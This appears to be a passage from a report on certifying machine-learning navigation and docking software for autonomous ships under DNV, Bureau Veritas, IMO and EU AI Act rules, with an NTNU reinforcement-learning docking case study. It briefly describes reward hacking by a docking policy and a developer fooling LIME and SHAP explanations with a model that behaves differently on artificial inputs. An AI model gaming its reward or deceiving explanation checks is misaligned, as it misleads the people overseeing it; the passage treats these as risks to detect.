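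3. The applicant analyses the risks and chooses measures against them. Earlier projects taught DNV to follow up each risk more closely, so that a reviewer can trace it to the measure that deals with it.
4. New technologies on the ship go through system qualification.
5. The applicant submits a strategy for verification and validation, carries out the tests and submits the reports.
6. DNV gives its assessment to the Administration, which decides.

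DNV can also review the safety of a pilot phase before the design is final. DNV engineer Are Jørgensen explains that some developers don't know what they will build until they have experimented, and that the review lets them "try and fail in a safe way". This suits learned software, which usually goes through many versions. Because the design can still change, results from an early version may be weak evidence of how the final one will perform.

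To pass, the concept must be at least as safe as a conventional ship. Where no flag State is involved, as with some small craft, DNV compares the concept with craft of the same size and use. DNV publishes no accident rate or number of successful tests that would be enough to pass, so its engineers must judge the concept from a body of documents. Vogler and colleagues say the industry still needs more detailed quantitative measures of performance, standardised testing and clearer competence standards for remote operators. If the concept passes, DNV may issue a statement of compliance with the guideline. Offshore Energy reports that the first such statement went to Ocean Infinity's Armada 78 concept.

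### System qualification

System qualification, in section 3.3, applies to one piece of technology, such as a collision-avoidance system. (The corresponding process in the 2021 edition is in Sec.3 [4], so an applicant should cite both the edition and the clause.) The developer defines what the system should do and submits evidence that it can do it safely. According to DNV's *Autoremote systems*, the assessment covers safety, performance, reliability, availability and maintainability.

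These properties come from conventional engineering, and some are awkward to apply to a neural network. A supplier can express a radar's reliability as the average number of hours between failures. A policy network hardly ever fails in that sense, because it returns a rudder command every time. Its reliability depends on how often the command is bad, and measuring that requires a definition of a bad command. Maintainability is also awkward to apply, because retraining produces a new controller.

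A developer can go through system qualification without a particular ship in mind. This can lead to a type approval, which covers a product design that many ships may use. If the system belongs to a ship going through concept qualification, it can instead receive a product certificate. Vogler and colleagues count the reuse of qualified technology among the scheme's advantages, since each new ship needs less work.

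Reusing a learned controller on a different ship is riskier than reusing a pump. A policy trained on a simulated ferry that stops within 20 metres may brake too late on a heavier ferry that needs 40. DNV should catch this during concept qualification, because it also has to assess whether each technology suits the ship's intended operation. A type approval helps with that assessment only to the extent that it describes the ships and waters for which the developer trained and tested the system.

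### What the scheme requires of learned software

DNV lists nine main areas for the updated guideline, from navigation functions to connectivity. Machine learning is not among them, and DNV's public descriptions of AROS do not mention it either. *Approvable AI for Autonomous Ships* (Murray, Rødseth and colleagues, 2022) had already found that the approval guidelines it reviewed, including DNV's 2021 edition, did not address AI-based systems in detail. DNV has separate guidance on machine learning, including the recommended practice DNV-RP-0671, but an applicant has to work out how it fits into the ship approval.

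Murray and colleagues consider it unrealistic to certify software that continues to learn at sea, because after some months the ship would no longer have the system that the classification society examined. They think a society could approve components whose training has ended if the developer can verify them for their intended use. But they warn that a fixed set of test cases may not reveal how a network performs in service, since its performance depends heavily on its training data.

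They propose using the network only in situations it handles well and having it call a human operator in all others. They consider perception the most suitable use, because recognising ships is a fairly constrained problem, whereas collision avoidance can depend on what another ship's officer decides to do. The alert that calls the operator should probably follow hand-written rules. This design would make approval easier, but it shifts much of the burden to the operator, who has to be ready when the alert comes.

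Software updates are another weak point. EU rules on marine equipment require consideration of design changes but do not explicitly require new software tests, according to *The Challenges of Building Trust in Autonomous Navigation Systems* (2025), by DNV researchers Vasanthan, van de Merwe and colleagues. The paper suggests that learning systems may need continuous assessment instead of a single approval.

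### Simulators and independent supervision

Simulation enters the process in the verification and validation strategy, and Vasanthan and colleagues expect much of the testing of navigation software to rely on it. An outside tester can treat the software as a black box, setting up an encounter, running it and judging the ship's behaviour without examining how the software works. This works equally well for neural networks and hand-written code, so the lack of rules on machine learning matters less here. The tester must still decide which encounters to run and when to stop. Some situations arise every few months and others once in a hundred years, and the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of variables.

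A simulator also has to be realistic, or a good score in it means little. DNV's *Proving the case for simulation-based testing* describes SEAOPS, a research project on fishing vessels in which DNV set out to develop a tool for large-scale simulation tests in its class services and a method for validating suppliers' simulators. Validation is especially important if the supplier trained a policy in the simulator used to test it. The policy can come to depend on an error in the simulator, such as a current that is always too weak, and further tests in that simulator will not expose the problem.

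Supervised autonomy requires a person who can stop or override the system, but DNV's public descriptions of the scheme do not specify how independent that person's tools must be from the software. Suppose a ferry's steering software and the display of its planned course both use the same network to process camera images. If the network misses a kayak, the software steers towards it while the display shows a clear channel, so the operator has no reason to press the stop button. The IMO's code is more explicit. It requires an override independent of the system it controls and calls for independent layers of protection. Applicants under AROS could adopt both provisions and also give the operator an unprocessed camera picture.

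### A small ferry

In this example, a 12-metre electric ferry under the Norwegian flag carries passengers across a 400-metre harbour channel at five knots. One neural network finds boats in camera images, and another, trained with reinforcement learning, chooses speed and heading. A host on board and an operator ashore can both stop the ferry. The owner wants supervised autonomy for navigation with hybrid control, which DNV labels AROS-NAV(SA,HC).

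The IMO's code does not cover passenger ships, so the owner has to deal with the Norwegian Maritime Authority, which has published guidance for uncrewed and partly uncrewed operations (RSV 12-2020). If the authority agrees, DNV can use its own guideline to evaluate the ferry. DNV's approval team has already verified concepts for vessels between 7 and 78 metres long, including passenger ferries.

The documents and tests might look like this:

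| Document or test | Content for the ferry |
|---|---|
| ConOps | Route, timetable, limits on wind, current, visibility and traffic, and the tasks of the software, host and remote operator |
| Safety, design and maintenance philosophies | The response to serious faults (stop and hold position), backup equipment, and who may change the software |
| Risk analysis | Hazards such as a kayak hidden behind a moored boat, each with a measure against it |
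| System qualification documents | Evidence on safety, performance, reliability, availability and maintainability for both networks and the sensors |
| Training record | Network versions, image sources, simulator and reward formula |
| Verification and validation strategy | The tests, the number of runs and the pass mark for each |
| Perception tests | Images of the harbour by day, at night and in rain, none of them used in training |
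| Simulated crossings | Varied traffic, including boats that ignore the rules |
| Fault tests | A frozen camera image, a wrong position, a lost data link and a failed thruster |
| Fallback and override tests | Holding position in the strongest permitted current, and stops by the host and by the remote operator |
| Harbour trials | Crossings with a skipper and no passengers, then with passengers |
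| Operator training | Competence of the remote operator under DNV's standard DNV-ST-0324 |

DNV's published document lists include the concept of operations, the philosophy documents, the verification and validation strategy, and the test reports. They do not include a training record, but without one nobody could check whether the perception tests used images that the system had not been trained on.

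A policy network can take an unsafe action without any fault in its hardware or code, so the risk analysis needs a method that can find hazards when nothing has broken. In a conventional failure analysis, engineers ask how each component could fail. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), they start from unsafe actions, such as "the ferry speeds up while a kayak is crossing", and work back to possible causes. Neurohr and colleagues cite a review in which STPA was the only method that researchers had applied with explicit attention to communication between ship and control centre.

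It is also hard to estimate how likely a bad decision is. EMSA's Risk-based Assessment Tool (RBAT) partly avoids this problem by rating the worst outcome, the ship's exposure to the conditions that could lead to it, and the measures that would limit the harm. A DNV study for EMSA proposed a fleet of ten small uncrewed passenger ferries, supervised from shore, as one of its test cases. Assessors using RBAT on the harbour ferry would focus on whether the stop routine works in time rather than on the policy's error rate. At five knots the ferry covers 30 metres in about 12 seconds. An operator who notices a kayak at that distance must react within a few seconds to leave the ferry enough room to stop.

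*Modular assurance of an Autonomous Ferry using Contract-Based Design and Simulation-based Verification* (2024) proposes dividing the system into parts with written contracts between them, which could make the evidence easier for the owner to update. A contract states what a part guarantees and under which assumptions. For example, the camera system might guarantee to report every kayak within 60 metres in clear weather, and the policy to stay 10 metres from every reported boat. If the owner retrains only the camera network, and tests show that it still meets its contract, the owner can keep the existing safety argument for the policy. The owner still needs to simulate the whole ferry, because safety also depends on how the ferry interacts with the traffic around it.

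If DNV is satisfied, it gives the navigation system a product certificate, supports the concept in its assessment and assigns the notation. The Norwegian Maritime Authority still has to approve the ferry before it can carry passengers.

### Who decides and who pays

DNV describes itself as a third-party verifier and acknowledges that flag and coastal States "hold ultimate approval responsibility". An AROS notation therefore doesn't entitle a ship to enter port.

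The applicant pays DNV for the verification and could take its next project to another classification society. This gives DNV a commercial reason to avoid being known as the strictest verifier, particularly where there is no published threshold to show that it was lenient. Another concern is that members of its approval team also advise flag States in the IMO's discussions on autonomous ships, so the same people may help to shape the rules, interpret them and check a customer's ship against them.

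The usual reply is that verifiers have duties beyond the contract. Vasanthan and colleagues point out that the independent bodies States appoint to examine ship equipment must meet strict requirements on competence, integrity and impartiality. The State can also withdraw its trust, and a classification society that approved a dangerous ship would damage the reputation its other business depends on. DNV has separate teams for approval and for research on autonomy, which may help, although both belong to the same company.

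This reply is fairly convincing for steel plates, because another surveyor can measure the same plate against the same rule. It is weaker for a learned controller, because the verifier may have helped choose the encounters, the simulator and the pass mark. An Administration with enough expertise could reduce this problem by running some test encounters itself before it decides, and keeping them secret from both the applicant and DNV.

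## Guidance and law written for machine learning

Neither the IMO's code nor DNV's AROS rules specify what evidence a neural network needs. DNV and Bureau Veritas, a French classification society, have each published voluntary guidance that deals directly with machine learning. The European Union's AI Act is a binding law, but for ship equipment it mainly governs what the European Commission must consider when it sets standards.

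### Claims backed by evidence

DNV published its recommended practice DNV-RP-0671 in 2023. It covers AI in any industry, and DNV distributes it with its energy standards rather than with the ship rules that contain AROS. According to DNV's *Recommended practice for assurance of AI-enabled systems*, the practice interprets the AI Act in practical terms and helps companies gather evidence that their systems comply. DNV also wants evidence that a system performs as intended, which legal compliance alone doesn't show.

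The developer starts by listing the concerns of people with a stake in the system and rewriting each one as a claim, a statement that could turn out to be false. For example, the concern that passengers might fall over becomes the claim that "the ferry touches the quay at 0.2 metres per second or less". Many claims are too broad to test, so the developer breaks them down until a test, a calculation or a document can settle each one. The result is an assurance case, which DNV (2026) describes as connecting claims such as "the system is safe" to verifiable evidence and stating the assumptions and reasoning in between.

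Suppose the owner of the small harbour ferry from the previous section adds a learned policy that brings the ferry alongside. Part of the assurance case might look like this (all the numbers are invented):

```
1    Docking injures nobody, in wind up to 10 m/s

     1.1  At least 999 of 1,000 dockings end with a contact
          speed of 0.2 m/s or less
          Evidence: 3,000 simulated dockings, all at or
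          below 0.17 m/s

     1.2  The simulator predicts contact speed to within
          0.03 m/s
          Evidence: 60 real dockings, measured and then
          repeated in the simulator

     1.3  The ferry stops and holds position if its position
          data fail
          Evidence: fault tests in the simulator and harbour

     1.4  The host can abort a docking at any moment
          Evidence: timed trials with several hosts
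```

If a fraction p of dockings end in a hard contact, the chance of seeing none in n independent dockings is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.001 and n = 3,000, that chance is about 5 percent. So 3,000 clean simulated dockings support claim 1.1 with 95 percent confidence, provided that the simulated wind, current and loading match what the ferry will meet in service. Sixty clean dockings in the real harbour would only rule out hard-contact rates above about 5 percent, so they appear under claim 1.2 as a check on the simulator. Because the simulator may be wrong by 0.03 m/s, simulated contact speeds must stay at or below 0.17 m/s.

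Writing out claim 1.1 also shows how weak it is. A ferry that docks 100 times a day could satisfy it and still hit the quay too hard every ten days. If the Administration accepted only one hard contact a year, the owner would need about 110,000 simulated dockings without one.

A reviewer can check every claim in such a case and still miss a hazard that nobody wrote down, such as a swimmer between the ferry and the quay. The claims therefore need to come from a proper hazard analysis, and someone other than the developer should look for any that are missing.

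### Why DNV wants continuous assurance

DNV argues that an AI system needs continuous validation because each data point collected can affect performance. It contrasts this with equipment that is approved for a fixed period, such as five years. A ship's class certificate also usually lasts five years, though surveyors visit every year during that time.

This reason applies fully only to a system that keeps learning. A docking policy with frozen parameters returns the same command for the same inputs in its fifth year as in its first. But the conditions around it can change. A thruster wears, the port replaces its fenders, or a new rental business brings kayaks into the channel. The original test evidence then comes from conditions that no longer exist.

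DNV's 2026 position paper makes this broader argument. As DNV's *Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* summarises it, risks come from interactions as well as from the AI component, so the paper's framework has four levels. For the ferry, these would be the network, the ferry with its sensors and thrusters, the harbour with its traffic, and the company's rules on who may release a new version of the software. DNV thinks suitable assurance methods already exist, but that companies need to combine them with MLOps, the routines software teams use to release, monitor and update models.

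The case for continuous assurance is strong for docking, because service quickly produces the data that trials could not. At 100 dockings a day, the ferry completes 3,000 in a month, and a sensor can record the contact speed of each. The owner could then support claim 1.1 without relying on the simulator. Continuous assurance helps less with collision avoidance, because dangerous encounters are rare and a month without one provides little evidence of how the policy would handle it.

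The claim structure also helps identify which evidence still applies after the owner retrains the policy. The old evidence for claim 1.1 no longer applies, since it describes a different network. The abort trials under 1.4 may remain valid if the abort button bypasses the policy. The simulator comparison under 1.2 remains valid only if the new policy approaches the quay at speeds and angles similar to those in the 60 measured dockings.

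DNV calls for real-time monitoring, regular updates to the evidence and re-evaluation of the risks. Somebody must also have the authority to act on a bad reading. A classification society acting between annual surveys would need access to the ferry's records and a rule agreed in advance, such as suspending the approval after three hard contacts in a month. Continuous assurance would also give DNV more paid work, which does not make its argument wrong but does give owners a good reason to ask what each extra check is likely to find.

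### Data, rewards and separate tests

Bureau Veritas' *Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems* (NI 692, 2025) is much more specific. It is a guidance note, and its recommendations use "should", so it is not binding by itself. An Administration could make it binding by including it in a ship's approval basis, and a buyer could do so by contract. A company that wants an assessment under the note submits 18 items of documentation, some from the *provider*, which develops the system, and others from the *deployer*, which adapts, operates and supervises it.

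The note has a significant gap in scope. It excludes the integration of machine-learning systems as components in larger systems, although it does recommend a test of compatibility with the rest of the system. It therefore gives little help with the systemic failures that applicants have to assess under the IMO's code. (The note also excludes language models, hand-written rules and cybersecurity.)

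Applicants who use both documents need to be careful with the term "operational envelope". In the IMO's code it applies to the whole ship, while Bureau Veritas uses it for the normal and degraded states of one machine-learning system. Bureau Veritas's running example is a supervised collision-avoidance system that needs visibility above two nautical miles and at least 90 percent data coverage from its sensors, both of which an examiner can measure. But the example also says the system has a limited ability to interpret complex port traffic, yet permits it to operate in port areas. An examiner should require a real applicant to resolve a contradiction like that.

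The two companies should record each dataset's source, size, earlier processing and known biases. In the example, most of the remote-sensing images of ships were taken in daylight, and the tracking data contain few small vessels. Such gaps are one possible meaning of "unintended bias", a phrase the IMO code doesn't explain. An examiner who reads this record would know to request night tests with small boats.

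For reinforcement learning, the provider should also describe the simulated environment, the states and the actions, and justify the reward function. The training set should share no instances with the other datasets. The IMO's code contains neither provision.

However, training and test datasets can easily be formally separate but too similar to test a policy well. If a simulator generates both from the same random rules, the test encounters will differ from the training encounters only in small ways. A policy can do well on them and still fail when a fishing boat suddenly stops in front of it. A better test set would include types of encounter that the training rules could not produce. NI 692 does not explicitly call for this, though its validation procedures include tests under unexpected conditions.

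Some recommendations seem to be written for a controller that keeps learning at sea. They call for the deployer to set boundaries for a "safe exploration zone" and limits on new actions in each episode, and for a qualified expert to supervise the agent continuously. The first two are of little relevance to a frozen policy, because it does not explore. The recommendation to log rewards in operation is more useful. The ship's computer can calculate the reward even when the policy no longer learns from it, and rewards well below those in training would be an early sign that the simulator was wrong.

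### Pass marks

The provider should evaluate the model on eight dimensions: performance, robustness, reproducibility, confidence, security, complexity, explainability and interpretability. For each, the provider should choose a metric, explain why it suits the task, set an acceptable score and report the result. This improves on a general principle such as "the system should be robust" because the provider has to commit to a specific score.

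Bureau Veritas illustrates the procedure with a network that finds vessels in images:

| Measure | Pass mark | Mean result | Lowest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap between the predicted and true box around an object | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Accuracy on deliberately disturbed images | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on inputs unlike the training data | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.76 |

The mean passes on every row, but the lowest result fails. In the example, this counts as a success. For safety, the low results are probably more informative, because they might all come from the same situation, such as small boats at dusk.

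The example also doesn't explain why an accuracy of 0.80, or one wrong answer in five, is safe enough. That error rate could be tolerable if the camera takes ten pictures a second and its errors are independent, but disastrous if it misses the same kayak in every picture. The developer could use DNV's method to justify the figure, starting from a claim such as "the ferry detects every kayak at 60 metres" and working out how often, and for how long, the network may miss one.

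Pass marks are even harder to set for a steering policy. The note's suggested metrics for decision-making models include cumulative reward and success rate. Cumulative reward measures how well the policy did by its designers' formula, so it can't detect errors in that formula. Success rate is more useful if someone other than the reward's author defines success.

Bureau Veritas must agree to any pass mark for use in operation. It may reject one that is too lenient; a maximum error rate of 0.3, for example, might be insufficient. The criteria should be "as stringent as possible", but the note sets no minimum.

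### Explanations and monitoring

NI 692 defines explainability as the degree to which people can understand a model's internal logic and decision-making. It suggests measuring explainability with visualisation tools or SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input contributed to an output. As with accuracy, the provider needs a metric and a pass mark. This goes further than chapter 10 of the IMO's code, which requires software to be explainable but does not include a way to measure explainability.

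Bureau Veritas gives sample pass marks for performance and robustness but none for explainability, where applicants most need help. Its note also has no test of whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it matches what the network computes. If SHAP attributes a turn to starboard mainly to the distance of ship B, an examiner could change that distance in the input and see whether the command changes as the explanation implies. Without such a test, a provider could satisfy the recommendation with an explanation that is convincing but unfaithful.

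During operation, automatic safeguards should respond when a sensor fails, input data are poor, the system leaves its intended domain, or a measured score crosses its limit. They might alert the operator or suspend autonomous control. In the example log, the delay must not exceed 1.5 seconds, the error rate must not exceed 0.08, and the network's confidence must be at least 80 percent.

A computer can measure delay directly, but to measure an error rate at sea it needs the right answers to compare against, and these usually don't exist for steering commands. It can read a network's confidence at every step, but networks can be highly confident in situations far from their training. The ferry's contact speed is better to monitor because it measures what happened. A collision-avoidance system could similarly record its closest distance to each ship.

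The operator should be able to halt or override the system at any time. In the note's sample test, the software responds to such commands in 0.78 seconds on average, against a limit of one second. This result does not include the time a person needs to notice the problem or the time the ship takes to stop, both of which are usually much longer than a second.

Bureau Veritas addresses retraining more clearly than the IMO's code does. Every update should go through each stage of the life cycle again, and the maintenance report should include new evaluation and validation reports. But Bureau Veritas recommends a new approval only if the change affects the operational context, which consists of the ConOps, the envelope and the ODD. If the ferry's owner retrains the docking policy for the same quay and wind limits, the new network needs new tests but perhaps no new approval.

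### The example risk assessments

An appendix to NI 692 contains three tables of sample risks, one on data, one on development and operation, and one on human factors. Each row gives a hazard, its causes, its consequences and the protections against it. The table below lists six of these hazards and adds a last column with a check that an examiner could make on the ferry's docking policy for each one.

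| Hazard | Consequence | Protection in the note | Possible check on the ferry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative data | Performance drops between development and service | Make training data similar to real data, or add examples | Compare a year of wind records at the quay with the winds in the simulator |
| Data leakage | High test scores, then failure in service | Separate the datasets properly | Run new dockings from starting positions that the developer has not seen |
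| Reward hacking | High reward through unsafe or inefficient navigation | Review the reward, test varied scenarios, supervise continuously | Show a skipper the dockings with the highest rewards |
| Silent failure | Performance declines unnoticed | Human supervision and alerts | Shift the position signal by one metre and time the response |
| Black-box model | Operators can't interpret the results | Train operators and make the model understandable to all of them | Ask operators to predict the next manoeuvre |
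| Overconfidence in the system | Wrong actions | Train users and tell them that they are dealing with machine learning | Plant an error in a training exercise and see who notices |

Reward hacking is the most useful entry for a learned controller. A docking policy that loses points for every second it takes might learn to approach fast and brake at the last moment, and its average reward would look excellent. Watching a few dockings would reveal the problem, which might not be apparent from the reward formula.

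Bureau Veritas's entry on silent failure is weaker because it defines a silent failure as one without errors, alerts or detectable anomalies, then lists alerts as a protection against it. An alert can help only if it uses something independent of the failing model, such as a second position sensor. Human supervision has a similar limitation, because a supervisor who sees nothing unusual has no reason to intervene.

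The sample tables contain no estimate of how likely a hazard is, and the note calls for a severity rating only "if possible". Many of the protections are also worded as if they were already in place, such as "Tests prove that model is accurate and generalizes well". They are useful prompts for a risk workshop, but a developer who copied them into an application would still have to supply the tests.

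The human-factors table has only two rows, covering overconfidence and mishandling in the first and conflicts of interest in the second. The conflict arises when a company provides both the system and its training data, and the listed protections are objective data selection and transparent documentation. Elsewhere the note adds a stronger protection, review of the data by an independent team. A supplier that runs the approval tests in its own training simulator has a similar conflict.

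Much of this material would let an outside examiner repeat the work. With the frozen network, version number, test cases and pass marks, an examiner can rerun the evaluation and compare the scores. With the simulator as well, the examiner can add new cases. Recommendations to "remain objective" or to make a model "fully understandable" do not describe a test that an examiner can repeat. An Administration could copy the repeatable items into an approval basis and set the pass marks itself.

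### How the AI Act reaches ship equipment

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, places its strictest product requirements on high-risk AI systems. These requirements, in Chapter III, Section 2, cover risk management, data, documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by the EU laws in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and the product needs third-party assessment before sale.

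Annex I of the EU AI Act divides product laws into two sections. Providers of high-risk systems for products in Section A, which includes toys, lifts and recreational craft, must meet the Act's requirements directly. Directive 2014/90/EU, on marine equipment, is in Section B. Under Article 2(2), as amended in July 2026, only Articles 6(1), 60a and 102 to 112 apply in full to high-risk systems in Section B products. The articles on regulatory sandboxes, in which authorities supervise trials of new AI, also apply, but only so far as the product law has incorporated the Act's requirements.

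The important provision for ships is Article 105. The European Commission's *Union submission to the 111th session of the International Maritime Organization* (2026) explains how it connects the Act to the directive. For a ship's radar, the chain would look like this:

1. A manufacturer adds a neural network that distinguishes small boats from wave echoes. The directive covers the radar because international rules require the flag State to approve it.
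2. A missed boat could endanger people, so the network is a safety component and the AI system is high-risk under Article 6(1).
3. Article 2(2) prevents the requirements of Chapter III from applying directly to the manufacturer.
4. Under Article 105, the Commission has to take the Section 2 requirements into account when it adopts technical specifications and testing standards for such equipment.
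5. An independent body assesses the radar against the resulting standards.

The manufacturer therefore has no duty under the Act itself to document the training images or measure robustness. That duty arises only once the Commission, or the IMO standards that EU marine rules rely on, include it in the radar requirements. The phrase "take into account" also leaves the Commission some freedom over how much of Section 2 to adopt. Bureau Veritas recommends stating a system's AI Act risk class in the ConOps, and it classes its sample collision-avoidance system as "high risk". NI 692 does not mention the exception for Section B, so a reader could easily conclude that every high-risk requirement applies to a ship's equipment.

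The directive also applies only to equipment on ships under EU flags, and the Commission's implementing regulation lists the types of equipment and their standards. A learned policy built into a listed navigation system would follow the chain above. A separate docking controller that matches no entry on the list appears to fall outside the directive, which would leave the flag State to approve the controller under other rules. As a result, a yacht's docking system could face the Act's requirements directly if it meets the conditions of Article 6(1), while the same system on a merchant ship would not.

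The July 2026 amendment also clarified that AI used only for non-safety purposes, such as convenience or performance optimisation, is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A program that reduces the ship's speed to save fuel would normally be exempt. The exemption would not apply if the same program could also choose a route across a shoal, because a fault might put the ship aground.

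### The new dates

According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), the amendment appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later. It kept the Act's general application date of 2 August 2026 but delayed the high-risk rules. The rules for high-risk systems under Article 6(1) now apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than in the original Act. The European Union attributed the delay to late standards and the late establishment of national authorities.

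Most of the postponed duties would not have applied directly to marine equipment, which limits the effect of the delay. But Article 6(1) is also postponed, so the high-risk classification of a ship's radar seems to be on hold until 2028.

The amendment moved industrial machinery from Section A to Section B, but the Commission has to write the corresponding AI requirements into the machinery regulation, and they should apply by 2 August 2028. The Commission mentions no such deadline for marine equipment in its account of Article 105.

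### The request to the IMO

In a draft submission on behalf of all 27 EU member States, the European Commission proposes that the IMO write a recommendation on performance standards for AI in navigational and communication equipment. The standards would apply only where the AI has a safety function, such as classifying radar objects, warning of groundings or processing distress alerts. The Commission argues that the IMO's framework for autonomous ships lacks sufficient procedures for assessing the reliability, robustness or transparency of such systems.

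According to the draft, without an objective standard, the bodies that certify equipment must either turn applicants away or approve AI under criteria that differ from one body to the next. A careful manufacturer then has no agreed way to show that its product is better.

The proposed standards would cover five areas:

- risk management
- data quality and governance
- accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity
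- human oversight and transparency
- traceability and documentation

The listed items closely follow Section 2 of the AI Act. If the IMO adopted them, the Commission could meet its obligation under Article 105 by referring to an international standard, and manufacturers would avoid a separate set of European rules. The list does not yet contain metrics, test methods or pass marks, so it adds no checkable evidence. The drafters left those details to the IMO's sub-committee on navigation and communications, with sessions in 2027 and 2028. NI 692 is already much more detailed than the list.

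The IMO has not agreed to start this work. The report of its May 2026 session does not list the proposal among those for new work, but does record a related paper by Austria and other States on the need for such standards. Delegations said the issue was important but that a formal proposal at the next session would be premature. Another view was that the work should also cover AI used ashore and the concerns of coastal and port States. The committee noted the paper and invited a proposal at a future session for a non-mandatory instrument on AI in safety-critical equipment. Its next session runs from 14 to 18 December 2026, so the Commission's target of 2028 looks optimistic.

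The draft would apply the standards through type approval. The European Commission expects this to add no shipboard procedures and little cost. Regulators already approve radars this way, but type approval is close to the one-time check that DNV considers inadequate for AI. The draft acknowledges that updates can create risks, but it does not specify what a manufacturer should do when it retrains a type-approved network.

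## A docking controller trained by reinforcement learning, and how it was explained

Under the IMO's code and the guidance from DNV and Bureau Veritas, an applicant has to decide how to explain a neural network and how to show that the explanation is right. Researchers at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) in Trondheim spent several years on this problem, working entirely in simulation with one docking controller. Ella-Lovise Rørvik trained the controller with reinforcement learning for a 2020 master's thesis, and Vilde Gjærum, Anastasios Lekkas and others then tried several ways of explaining its commands.

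### Why docking is hard

Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues (2021) point out in *Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees* that wind and current affect a ship more as it slows down near a quay. A rudder also loses much of its effect at low speed because it needs water flowing past it, so many ships dock with thrusters. The simulated NTNU ship has three: a tunnel thruster in the bow that pushes sideways, and two azimuth thrusters at the stern that can turn to push in different directions. Many combinations of force and angle give the same overall push, so there is no single right command.

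A docking controller has to bring the ship within a metre or so of the quay, which is also the main obstacle. In open water, a cautious controller can leave more room. A gust that moves the ship sideways at 0.2 metres per second carries it six metres in half a minute. *Optimization-Based Automatic Docking and Berthing of ASVs Using Exteroceptive Sensors* (2020) describes docking as often challenging even for experienced helmsmen.

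Conventional controllers usually need an accurate mathematical model of the ship, and the forces near a quay are hard to model. The main argument for reinforcement learning is that the controller needs no explicit model, although errors in the simulator can still affect the policy.

### The Trondheim agent

At each step, the network receives nine numbers:

- the distance to the berthing point, ahead and sideways, and the difference between the ship's heading and the heading it needs at the quay
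- the ship's forward speed, sideways speed and rate of turn
- the distance and direction to the nearest obstacle
- a yes-or-no value for whether the ship has touched anything, which matters only in training

The network returns five commands. Two set the force of the stern thrusters, between 70 kilonewtons (kN) backwards and 100 kN forwards, and two set their angles, up to 90 degrees either way. The fifth sets the bow thruster's force, up to 50 kN to either side. The network has two layers of 400 units each between its inputs and outputs, which gives it about 166,000 parameters.

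The reward has four parts. The agent earns points for being near the berthing point and, once it is close, for having the right heading. It loses points near obstacles and loses 600 if it touches one, which also ends the run. With these three parts alone, the agent hesitated to approach the berth, because the quay counted as an obstacle. Rørvik therefore added a fourth part that rewards the agent for reducing its distance to the berthing point.

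The agent discounts later rewards by a factor γ of 0.99 per step, so a collision 100 steps ahead lowers the value of its present command by only about 220 points. An examiner would want to know what the agent could gain by accepting that risk.

Rørvik used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much one batch of experience can change the policy. This limit makes a few unusual runs less likely to push the policy into a poor strategy. The agent first learned to hold a position, then to berth from nearby, then to reach the berth area from outside the harbour. Finally it learned the whole task, starting up to 400 metres from the berth. Training took about six million steps, or at least 2,400 attempted dockings.

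The simulation included no external forces on the ship, so the agent learned to dock without wind, which is one of the main reasons docking is hard. The reward also did not account for COLREG or harbour speed limits.

*Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees* (Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas, 2021) reports that every run ended either at the berth or in contact with an obstacle, and that a simpler model imitating the agent failed approximately 3 percent more often. It does not give the agent's own success rate or make clear whether the 3 percent is relative or in percentage points. If the agent failed in 100 of 1,000 runs, the imitation could have failed in 103 or 130. The paper also counts any contact as a failure, though a real ship may bump gently against the quay. An approver would need the agent's own failure rate, with a realistic definition of failure,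 before any explanation of its commands.

### Dividing the credit among the inputs

A *feature attribution* divides the credit for one command among the network's inputs. *Explainable AI methods on a deep reinforcement learning agent for automatic docking* (Løver, Gjærum and Lekkas, 2021) applied three attribution methods to the docking agent: LIME, SHAP and linear model trees.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) works by making small changes to the ship's current state:

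1. The program creates many states that differ slightly from the current one.
2. It runs the network on each of them and records the commands.
3. It fits a simple formula to the results, giving more weight to the states closest to the current one.
4. The coefficients in that formula show how strongly each input affects the command nearby.

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) is based on a method from game theory for dividing a payment among players who earned it together. It replaces some inputs with typical values and measures how the command changes. In an example with invented numbers, the ship is 40 metres from the berth and approaching at 1 metre per second, and the network commands 22 kN astern (backwards).

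| Distance | Speed | Command |
|---|---|---|
| Typical | Typical | 0 kN |
| Actual | Typical | +12 kN |
| Typical | Actual | −20 kN |
| Actual | Actual | −22 kN |

Putting in the actual distance before the speed changes the command by +12, while putting it in after the speed changes the command by −2. SHAP credits distance with the average, +5. Speed likewise gets the average of −20 and −34, which is −27. The two credits add up to −22, the full difference from the typical case. Remman and Lekkas, in *Using Shapley Additive Explanations to Explain a Deep Reinforcement Learning Agent*, list another useful property, which is that if a model changes so that it relies more on an input, that input's credit should not fall.

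Eight inputs give 256 such combinations for every command. SHAP can estimate the result from a sample of them, but Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas still consider it very demanding to compute, which is a problem for a ship that constantly needs new commands.

Both methods also run the network on artificial states, some of which are impossible. If SHAP combines a typical distance to the berth with the actual distance to the nearest obstacle, the resulting state may place the ship both 200 metres and two metres from the quay. The network's command for that state still affects the explanation. A dishonest developer could exploit this by building a model that behaves differently on artificial inputs, an attack researchers demonstrated against LIME and SHAP in 2020.

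### Linear model trees

A linear model tree imitates the network across all the situations in its data, instead of explaining one command at a time. It is a *surrogate model*, a simpler model that people can read. The tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the ship's state, such as "is the berth more than 50 metres away?" The answers lead to a *leaf*, which corresponds to one region of possible states. Within that region, a linear formula predicts each of the network's commands:

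command = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₈x₈ + c

Here x₁ to x₈ are the inputs (the trees can ignore the contact value), and the weights w and the constant c are different in every leaf. The share of the credit that goes to input k is

share of k = wₖxₖ / (|w₁x₁| + … + |w₈x₈|)

A tree with two leaves, two inputs and one thruster might look like this, again with invented numbers. The inputs are the distance to the berth, d, in metres and the approach speed, v, in metres per second.

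```
              Is d greater than 50?
              /                   \
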